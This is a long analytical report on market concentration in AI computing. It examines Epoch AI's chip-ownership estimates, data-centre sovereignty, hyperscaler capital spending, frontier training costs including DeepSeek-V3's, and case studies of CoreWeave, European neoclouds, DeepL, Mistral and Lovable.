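Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In a newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. Both versions show the share rising, but they differ by a few percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

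Google owns the most AI computing capacity by a wide margin. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer has delivered, mostly from reported revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Finally, it converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign because Nvidia has so many customers. Epoch AI puts the Nvidia chips it can't assign to a named owner in a category called "Other", which includes most neoclouds.

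Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo model, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The headline figure is the median of the results, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the TPUs that Google owns, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

These ranges can make comparisons between companies look less certain than they are. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 9 and 11 million chips, and one company bought 20 per cent of them while another bought 18 per cent. The first has between 1.8 and 2.2 million chips and the second between 1.62 and 1.98 million. The ranges overlap, but the first company has more chips whatever Nvidia's total is, because an error in that total changes both companies' figures by the same proportion. For the same reason, the five companies' combined share is probably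 more reliable than the estimate of how many chips they own.

Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes the five companies' share too low, though these chips are few compared with Google's. Its headline estimate also leaves out chips smuggled into China, which makes the share too high. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 2024, but even several times that number would hardly change the result, because the world total is around 20 million H100-equivalents. Timing may matter more, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker records the revenue, which can be months before the chip is running in a data centre.

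The rise from 63 to 71 per cent supports the critics, because it happened while large sums were going into new AI companies. But it may not have continued after the end of 2025, when the figures stop. Since then, Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds and other businesses have grown much faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

Ownership of AI computing capacity is probably no more concentrated than the cloud market by the HHI, even though five companies own 71 per cent of it. Google has about 25 per cent and Meta about 10 per cent, which leaves about 36 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The index for the five is at least 1,157, if those three own equal amounts, and at most about 1,470, if one of them owns nearly as much as Google. Smaller owners would add perhaps another 100 points.

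Not all of this capacity is for rent. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made its estimates, and it used many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Instagram and Facebook. Google has said about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which also runs Google's Gemini models for paying companies. A start-up looking for chips therefore has a different and smaller set of suppliers than the ownership figures describe.

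### Capacity on long leases

When an AI developer rents chips, Epoch AI counts the cloud company as their owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. Its main evidence is the electrical capacity that developers disclose, along with financial filings and studies of large data centres.

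| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses. The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because OpenAI has published its total electrical capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

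The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Allowing for the time chips take to install, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running at that point, so the five developers were using between 38 and 51 per cent of them. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, advertising systems and scientific work. A company can therefore own a large share of the world's AI chips without having a large share of frontier AI. Microsoft and Amazon own far more chips than OpenAI, but Epoch AI believes that their own model laboratories are well behind those of Google and Meta.

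Under a long lease, the tenant decides what to train and whom to serve, while the owner decides what to build next and on what terms to renew. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 per cent of all the capacity sold. If they had rented every chip from the five hyperscalers, and if control belonged entirely to the tenant, the hyperscalers' share of the world's capacity would fall from 71 to about 56 per cent, which is still more than half. The true adjustment is smaller, since OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave.

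Hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies. Microsoft rents them from neoclouds and then rents them out to its own customers, and Meta has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The companies counted in the 71 per cent therefore also rent some of the chips outside it.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its neighbour Colossus 2. Both belong to SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with Anthropic. The price is up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal is evidence that a large developer can get capacity from outside the established clouds. But Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, and few other developers could afford to do the same.

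Large tenants may soon matter more. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and doubles in about two and a half years. OpenAI's capacity did grow fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, though Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long once the largest developers are using most of the world's capacity. Tenants of that size could bargain hard with cloud companies and would leave less capacity for everyone else, but a count of chip owners would not show this change.

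### The location and nationality of data centres

A data centre's location and the laws its operator must obey also matter to governments outside the United States. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, distinguishes three levels of "compute sovereignty": whether a country has AI data centres on its territory, whether domestic companies own them, and whether domestic companies supply the chips inside them.

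The researchers took a census of nine public cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). For each provider, they counted "cloud regions" (clusters of large, connected data centres) and recorded which regions offered AI accelerators.

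ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in only 33 countries, had accelerators. The European Union had 27, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. In nine of the 33 countries the hardware was suitable only for inference, so a developer there could run a model on a local public cloud but would have to train it elsewhere.

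Of the countries with AI data centres, only the United States, China and a handful in Europe had any owned by a domestic cloud company. Nvidia supplied most of the chips in these data centres, so even European countries with a domestic provider usually depended on an American chip designer.

The census is good evidence of where public cloud providers offer AI hardware, but it does not measure computing power, because it counts a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand. China has 17 per cent of the AI regions in the census, while Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. The European Union has slightly more AI regions than the United States, but this does not show that it has more computing power.

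The result also depends partly on which providers the census covers. All nine are American, Chinese or European, so a country such as India or Japan couldn't qualify as sovereign at the ownership level, no matter how many data centres its own companies had. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers outside the census may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* avoids some of these problems by covering 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and weighting each by its investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. By this measure, American companies operate 48 per cent of the total. That is a very large share for one country's companies to have abroad, and it means that a government can approve a data centre at home whose operator is still subject to American law. But companies from other countries operate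 slightly more than half, which the critics' descriptions of American control tend to leave out.

### Capital spending

The critics also cite capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, because today's market shares may not last if one company is building much faster than another. The AI Now Institute put the large technology companies' capital spending at more than $180 billion in 2024 and expected a further $300 billion in 2025. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses and delivery equipment, so not all of this money goes into AI.

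The institute's figures imply growth of about two-thirds in a year, which fits Epoch AI's finding that hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent annually. In May 2026 the companies told investors to expect similar growth that year. Growth of 70 per cent from the institute's $300 billion would give about $510 billion for 2026.

The actual amounts are probably higher. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, an anonymous web page, puts the spending of the five biggest cloud companies at $256 billion in 2024 and $443 billion in 2025, with early company guidance of $645 billion for 2026. The page is a weak source, but its 73 per cent increase from 2024 to 2025 is close to Epoch AI's growth rate. If the page's totals are roughly right, the institute either counted fewer companies or underestimated how much they would spend. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending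 on AI by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

Spending on this scale is a serious barrier to entry. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft made a combined operating profit of about $115 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that capital spending now uses up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. A newcomer without profits from a large existing business has to borrow the money or raise it from investors.

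But the spending is also evidence of rivalry. Firms that don't fear competitors usually keep prices high by limiting supply, while these companies are adding capacity about as fast as they can get chips and electricity. Some of this expansion may be an attempt to discourage newcomers, but its scale is hard to reconcile with Jacobin's description of the cloud companies as a cartel.

Governments spend far less on computing capacity than the large cloud companies do. In 2023 the AI Now Institute compared national computing programmes worth hundreds of millions of dollars with Amazon's plan to invest $35 billion in data centres in Virginia alone. Britain planned to spend £100 million on computing capacity, less than 0.5% of Amazon's figure. The institute also doubted that such programmes would change the market. It pointed out that the original proposal for the National AI Research Resource,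 an American scheme to give academics access to computing power, would have amounted to one or a few licensing contracts with the large cloud companies.

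## Estimates of what it costs to train a frontier model

Large cloud companies' capital spending pays for data centres with many uses, so it is a poor guide to what one competitive model costs. Estimates for a single model also vary widely depending on what they include. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, the estimate is about $40 million if it covers only electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. The hardware itself cost about $800 million.

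### The AI Now Institute's figures

In its 2023 guide, the AI Now Institute put the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, at $500,000 to $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and about $50 million for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure came from a calculation someone had shared online. The institute said GPT-4's overall training cost was probably more than $100 million, because developers also use compute for trial and error before the final run. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also gave a figure of "more than" $100 million, but it isn't clear what he was counting.

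The GPT-3 range comes from *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023), a post by Guido Appenzeller, Matt Bornstein and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their own estimate of $560,000 assumes Nvidia A100 chips, which are faster than the ones OpenAI used, running constantly at full speed. The $4.6 million matches a 2020 estimate by the cloud provider Lambda. The low end is therefore closer to the cost of repeating GPT-3 in 2023 under ideal conditions, and the high end is probably closer to what OpenAI paid.

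The guide also cites the post for the claim that AI companies spend "more than 80% of their total capital on compute resources". In the post, the firm wrote that it had seen "many companies" spend more than 80 per cent of their "total capital raised". The institute left out "many" and dropped "raised" from inside the quotation marks without marking the omission.

The 80 per cent figure is a share of capital raised, which excludes revenue from customers. A start-up that raises $50 million from investors, earns another $50 million from customers and spends $40 million on compute has spent 80 per cent of the capital it raised but only 40 per cent of the money it took in. The investors who made the claim did so in passing, about companies they had seen, and gave no names, numbers or survey to support it. It probably describes start-ups that train their own models. According to the same post,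 many others never need to run their own infrastructure because they can pay to use somebody else's model.

### From operations to dollars

An outsider can estimate the cost of a final training run by working out how many arithmetic operations it took, how many hours of chip time those operations needed, and what each hour cost. a16z's rule of thumb for transformers, the design behind most language models, is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are short pieces of text, about four characters long on average. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

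GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or recovering from failures, so suppose they achieve 35 per cent of that peak, a proportion known as utilisation:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 53 million chip-hours

At $1 an hour the run costs $53 million, and at $2 it costs $107 million. The AI Now Institute's estimate of $50 million is therefore reasonable for a very large customer that pays a low price.

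The A100's peak speed is public, but OpenAI has not disclosed the other inputs. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous web page that seems to repeat leaked details, gives 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations on about 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, with utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent. That amounts to 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which agrees well with the calculation. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the utilisation figure could have been calculated from the other three, and Epoch AI's estimate may draw on the same leak.

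Price is the least certain input. In April 2023 the hourly price of an A100 without a long contract varied almost fourfold between cloud providers, according to a16z, and most large customers negotiated their own terms. The cost, by contrast, changes by only about an eighth across the leaked utilisation range.

### The 2024 cost study

The most thorough public estimates come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University. The paper covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release.

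In their preferred method, hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value a year as better chips come out. The cost of a training run is the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. New hardware worth $800 million would lose around $65 million in the three months or so that GPT-4 took to train. The estimate for GPT-4 is lower, at $40 million, because it was trained on A100s, which had been on the market for some time and were worth less by then.

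The second method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price, as in the calculation above. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think these estimates are too high, because most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The gap can be much wider for a single model. Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels, put the cost of training a frontier model at nearly $200 million. That is almost certainly an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra based on the price of renting chips. Cottier and colleagues' preferred method gives $30 million for the same model. Google pays far less for its own chips than a customer would pay to rent them.

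The two methods agree much more closely on how fast costs grew. The first puts growth at 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the second at 2.5-fold. The growth rate is therefore better established than the cost of any particular model, although excluding models trained on Google's chips raises it to about 3-fold a year.

For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the researchers also estimated the cost of the whole development process. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of it, research staff 29 to 49 per cent (including their company equity) and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. Accelerators made up an average of 44 per cent of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run, and other server parts and networking made up most of the rest. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much time each person named on a technical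 paper had spent on the model.

Hardware for GPT-4's whole development came to $90 million, so adding staff takes the total comfortably past the AI Now Institute's $100 million.

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. This assumes that a cost of $40 million grows 2.4-fold a year for almost four years. Across the confidence interval for the growth rate, the result would range from about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

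### Costs in 2026

The forecast looks somewhat high so far. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it about 18 times the cost. The actual rate was close to 2.0-fold, at the bottom of the study's interval, though a more expensive run could be missing if its developer published too little for an estimate.

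The cost estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, shows how uncertain these figures are. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values give a cost of about $390 million, while the lowest values give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion.

Final training runs are now a small part of what developers spend on compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about 10 per cent of it on the final runs of released models. The share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

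In 2023 the AI Now Institute estimated the cost of training GPT-4 by roughly doubling the cost of its final run to allow for trial and error. The newer evidence suggests multiplying by four to ten, although this also covers basic research that can't be attributed to any single model.

Developers have a good reason to spend on experiments, which can show whether a method works before a company commits hundreds of millions of dollars to it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

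Total spending has grown much faster than the cost of a final run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, a final run costing $500 million would equal less than five days' spending. Much of the money pays for serving customers, but a developer without similar funds could not keep up with Anthropic by paying for one large run.

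### The projection that costs would exceed US GDP

The AI Now Institute's guide also reports that, if models keep growing at the same pace, "some estimates" put compute costs above the entire gross domestic product of the United States by 2037. Its source is "This Can't Go On(?)", a 2023 blog post by Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Meyer reports that Heim was warning about the hardware for a single model. Heim expected growth to hit limits, and pointed out that even a training run costing 1 per cent of GDP would need to produce a very capable model. The guide uses the projection to show how expensive compute is, which makes it look more like a forecast than it was.

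The date given in an earlier projection of this kind has already passed. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI researchers' finding that the compute behind the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They projected that if this trend continued, the largest model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026 if computing prices stayed the same, or by November 2026 if the computing power available for a dollar doubled every four years.

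US GDP is now about $30 trillion, tens of thousands of times the cost of the largest known run. Lohn and Musser did not expect their projection to come true. They made it to show that the trend would have to break within two or three years.

Small differences in the growth rate also shift the date by several years. Costs would have to rise 750,000-fold to get from GPT-4's $40 million to $30 trillion, which would take until 2038 at 2.4-fold a year, 2035 at 2.9-fold and 2042 at 2.0-fold. All three rates are within the 2024 study's confidence interval, so 2037 is a fair reading of the trend.

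The trend can't last. Costs could grow quickly at first because the largest runs cost a tiny part of what rich companies could afford. As runs get bigger, each increase needs investors who expect to earn their money back. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extends the 2024 study's growth rate to 2035, gets nearly $6 trillion for one model and rejects the result as implausible. Developers can also stop enlarging their runs when spending the money elsewhere gives better results, as they have partly done by moving compute into experiments.

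None of this weakens the institute's argument about concentration by much. A thousandth of US GDP is still $30 billion, and very few companies could pay that for a training run.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model close to the best then available for less than $6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this cost from an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

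| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from the model's size and training data. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price for computing.

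At the same $2 an hour, GPT-4's final run would have cost $107 million, 19 times as much. Better chips explain part of the difference, since an H800 is about three times as fast as an A100. DeepSeek's run also needed only about a sixth as many operations. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Applying the rule of thumb to those 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

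The $5.6 million leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, staff, data and the purchase of the chips. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, all of that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The 2,048 chips might have cost about $65 million to buy and install, at the price per chip implied by the estimates for GPT-4's hardware. The $5.6 million is the cost of one run, so it isn't comparable to the billions that American companies spend each year on their whole business.

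Other developers have reported similar amounts of computing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 for Apertus, a Swiss model. At $2 an hour, those runs would cost about $4 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's run was impressive for its time, but the figure is ordinary for an efficient model well below the largest size.

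### Efficiency and total demand

The AI Now Institute argues that savings like these make AI cheaper and so raise total demand for compute, which means the big cloud companies gain anyway. Economists call this effect on demand the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

A lower price doesn't always raise total spending. If the price of a task falls from $10 to $1 and customers buy five times as many, total spending halves. It rises only if they buy more than ten times as many.

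AI seems to have passed this test easily. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI reports that compute spending grew about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI over roughly the same period. If Anthropic had spent its money only on more of the same performance, the amount it bought would have grown about 50-fold a year, but it also paid for better models and more research. Hyperscalers' capital spending also rose by about 70 per cent in the year after DeepSeek published its figure, when a lasting fall in demand should have shown up.

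But rising spending doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise. Models also became able to do much more, and customers would have paid for some of that even at the old prices. A better test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model and see how much more its customers used it. Efficiency must explain some of the growth, since much of today's use would be unaffordable at 2023 prices, but the totals don't show how much.

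The claim that the big cloud companies benefit needs separate evidence. The revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google has grown enormously, but their combined share of the cloud market is no larger than it was in 2023.

### Leading and catching up

The cost of a final training run understates the barrier to entry for a company that wants to lead. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, called even hundreds of millions of dollars "trivial" for the largest technology firms. The greater obstacles are the experiments before the run and the data centres that serve customers after it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer can rent computing power instead, but a16z found that large customers often had to commit to one to three years, which means promising a lot of money before the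 model brings in any revenue.

Most of these costs are also fixed. Spending $5 billion on research takes a tenth of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion, and all of it if it earns $5 billion. This favours companies that already have many customers, which is probably the strongest argument that cost leads to concentration.

Matching an existing model is far cheaper than training a new frontier model. CNAS, an American think tank, estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, the $107 million cost of training GPT-4 would have fallen to about $600,000 by now. The computing power needed for a run of that scale is also no longer rare. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month.

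A follower can also save on research, because publications and rival products show it which ideas work and it can train on the output of better models. If followers do save this way, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, so the evidence for a large saving is limited.

Falling costs also reduce what followers can charge. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold in a year, a company that matches last year's best model can expect to charge about a thirteenth of last year's price. It can still find customers, since many tasks don't need the best model. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models deliver 90 per cent of the flagships' capability at a sixth of the cost. But to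 stay even that close, a follower has to keep paying to train new models while charging much less than the leaders.

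## Case studies of new entrants and open-weight models

Companies that set out to avoid the dominant suppliers should provide the strongest evidence against the critics' claim about dependence. CoreWeave built a new cloud. DeepL, a German translation company, trained its own models and ran them on its own servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. All of them still buy from other companies, so the test of dependence is whether each could have found its chips, cloud capacity, capital or customers elsewhere.

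### CoreWeave

CoreWeave started as a cryptocurrency miner, and its graphics chips turned out to suit AI. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported when the company filed to go public. It expects at least $13 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). A newcomer can evidently build a large AI cloud in four years, which is evidence against any strong version of the claim that only the established clouds can supply compute.

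But much of that growth came from an established cloud company. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and one other customer provided 15 per cent. In 2025 Microsoft's share rose to about 67 per cent, according to the annual report, which the anonymous web page *Primary documents* quotes at length. The HHI can also measure concentration among a seller's customers, and Microsoft's share alone gives CoreWeave's customer base an index of at least 67², or 4,489.

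CoreWeave would still have grown quickly without Microsoft. Its other customers paid it about $730 million in 2024, some 45 times its entire revenue two years earlier. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* reports that no customer accounted for more than 35 per cent of the backlog (revenue under contract but not yet earned), down from 85 per cent at the start of the year. Intrator also wrote that nine of the ten leading model providers were customers. The backlog is a better guide to the future than last year's revenue, but three customers could still account for all of it without any of them exceeding 35 per cent.

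CoreWeave depends on Nvidia more completely. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, all its GPUs are Nvidia's, because its customers' contracts specify them. It couldn't switch to AMD's chips to get a better price unless those customers agreed. It also has no long-term contracts that guarantee supply, so a supplier could raise prices at short notice. The three largest suppliers' share of its purchases fell from 90 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but it may not have relied less on Nvidia, since server makers sell machines containing Nvidia's chips.

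CoreWeave has borrowed most of its capital. A year before the latest results, Fortune (2025) reported $14 billion of debt and another $34 billion of scheduled lease payments. Revenue and interest costs have both grown very fast since then.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest | $311 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
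| Interest as a share of revenue | about 23% | about 23% |

CoreWeave's growth has not made its debt easier to carry. Without interest expense, it would have made a pre-tax profit of about $137 million in the latest quarter. It also plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue, so it has to keep raising money.

In its results for the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave listed a $3.1 billion loan backed by its computing equipment, more than $10 billion of unsecured debt and convertible bonds, and $1 billion from Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a customer. By November the company had ruled out new unsecured debt for now. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business".

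Customers now supply some of CoreWeave's funding. According to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), they paid $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than the company's operations generated in cash. CoreWeave expects $9 billion in prepayments. Customers that have paid for capacity they haven't yet received need CoreWeave to survive, so each side depends on the other. Smaller customers can't easily pay in advance to secure capacity.

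None of this means that CoreWeave is about to fail. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" in August, when the backlog stood at $104.2 billion. By the next set of results, the backlog had reached $132.5 billion, about ten times the company's expected revenue for 2026. But CoreWeave will only collect that money if its customers can pay, and it has so much debt that it could not wait long if a large customer delayed.

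### European AI clouds

European governments have more reason than most to want new cloud companies, since American hyperscalers have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European companies about 15 per cent. These figures appear in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026), which studies 19 alternative AI clouds operating in Europe. Thirteen are neoclouds, including CoreWeave, and six are conventional cloud companies that have added AI chips. Saari is a fellow at the AI Now Institute.

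The newcomers compete on price. Saari and Wu cite figures from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research group, that put the average hourly price of an eight-chip Nvidia H100 server at $98 from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud. These are prices for customers without a contract, so the gap is probably smaller for large customers, but for everybody else a neocloud is a serious alternative at about a third of the price.

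The study's main doubt is whether the neoclouds can survive at such prices. Many borrow against their chips, which lose value each time Nvidia brings out a better one. Saari (2026), in *Political Economy of the Private AI*, compares Nvidia to a car salesman who wants a taxi driver to buy a new car every year. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and customers use it 80 per cent of the time. Spread over five years, the purchase price is about 86 cents per hour of use. If the chip is obsolete after three years, the figure is $1.43, and if customers also use it only 40 per cent of the time, it is $2.85. These figures exclude electricity, staff and interest.

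Saari and Wu argue that many of the largest neoclouds keep their chips busy by acting as "overflow capacity" for the hyperscalers. Hospitals and defence ministries might prefer a European supplier, but they don't need enough computing to fill the data centres. There is less evidence for this than for the financing problem. Saari acknowledges that customer data are highly confidential and points instead to American providers, which get most of their revenue from hyperscalers. CoreWeave fits that description well. It is plausible, but still a guess, that a small Dutch or Finnish cloud does too.

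Nvidia is an investor, supplier and customer in much of this market. It also runs a marketplace where customers can rent chips from many clouds at once, which helps a small cloud find business but makes its service easier to replace. Nvidia wants more buyers that don't design their own chips, so for now its interests match the neoclouds', except on how long a chip should last.

Public money doesn't always help challengers. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, part of a series with the AI Now Institute, report that the European Investment Fund's infrastructure portfolio contains one data-centre investment, an Italian project. They cite the project as an example of public schemes that take on large AI companies as anchor customers because no other customers can fill the building.

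### DeepL, Mistral and Lovable

DeepL is the most instructive of the European companies because it had already achieved what many politicians want. It launched in 2017, and its translations beat Google's in accuracy assessments. It trained its own models on Nvidia chips at a data centre in Sweden, and made a selling point of processing customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also start using Amazon Web Services.

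Kaltheuner and Saari attribute the decision to DeepL's circumstances. Multinational customers want the same service everywhere, and live voice translation would be too slow if speech had to travel from Asia to Sweden and back. DeepL also hoped to list its shares in 2026, so investors would have disliked heavy borrowing to build data centres abroad. Companies can also buy DeepL on Amazon's online marketplace through an account they already have.

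The authors conclude that no European provider could have offered what DeepL needed. That may be true, but they infer DeepL's reasons from the market rather than from the company's own records. They also don't show that DeepL lacked a choice among the American clouds. Some of the advantages they describe, such as servers close to users on every continent, are ordinary benefits of scale that customers would also value in a competitive market. Amazon's marketplace is more worrying, because the company's existing hold on business customers gives it an advantage that a rival with equally good servers would lack.

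Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, has started building its own cloud. It had been the flagship customer of Scaleway, a French cloud company. In June 2025 it announced a cloud service, Mistral Compute, and plans for a 100-megawatt data centre south of Paris with the British neocloud Fluidstack. Saari and Wu cite a later report that Fluidstack was backing away from the investment. Mistral also announced a much larger site with over 1.4 gigawatts of capacity.

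Nvidia supplies the chips and some of the support for this expansion, so Mistral is relying less on other companies' clouds but still depends on the dominant chip designer. Its capital is more European, with the Dutch company ASML leading a €1.7 billion funding round in 2025. Publishing its models also gives Mistral a route to customers that no cloud company controls, although it earns nothing directly when someone downloads and runs a model for free.

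Lovable is a Swedish company whose customers build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. It doesn't train a leading model of its own. *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) describes it as a distribution channel for American models, since part of what its customers pay goes to the companies that supply them. Its investors include CapitalG, a fund belonging to Google's parent company. Anthropic has since moved into the same business. A supplier that becomes a competitor is dangerous for a small company because it sets the price of the company's main input. But Lovable can buy from several model developers, which DeepL could not do with its own data centre, and it benefits whenever they undercut one another.

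### What the cases can establish

DeepL ran a successful AI business for almost nine years without moving its customers' data to a hyperscaler, which is enough to disprove the claim that no company can. The DeepL account also helps explain how dependence comes about, because it describes pressures that market-share figures don't capture.

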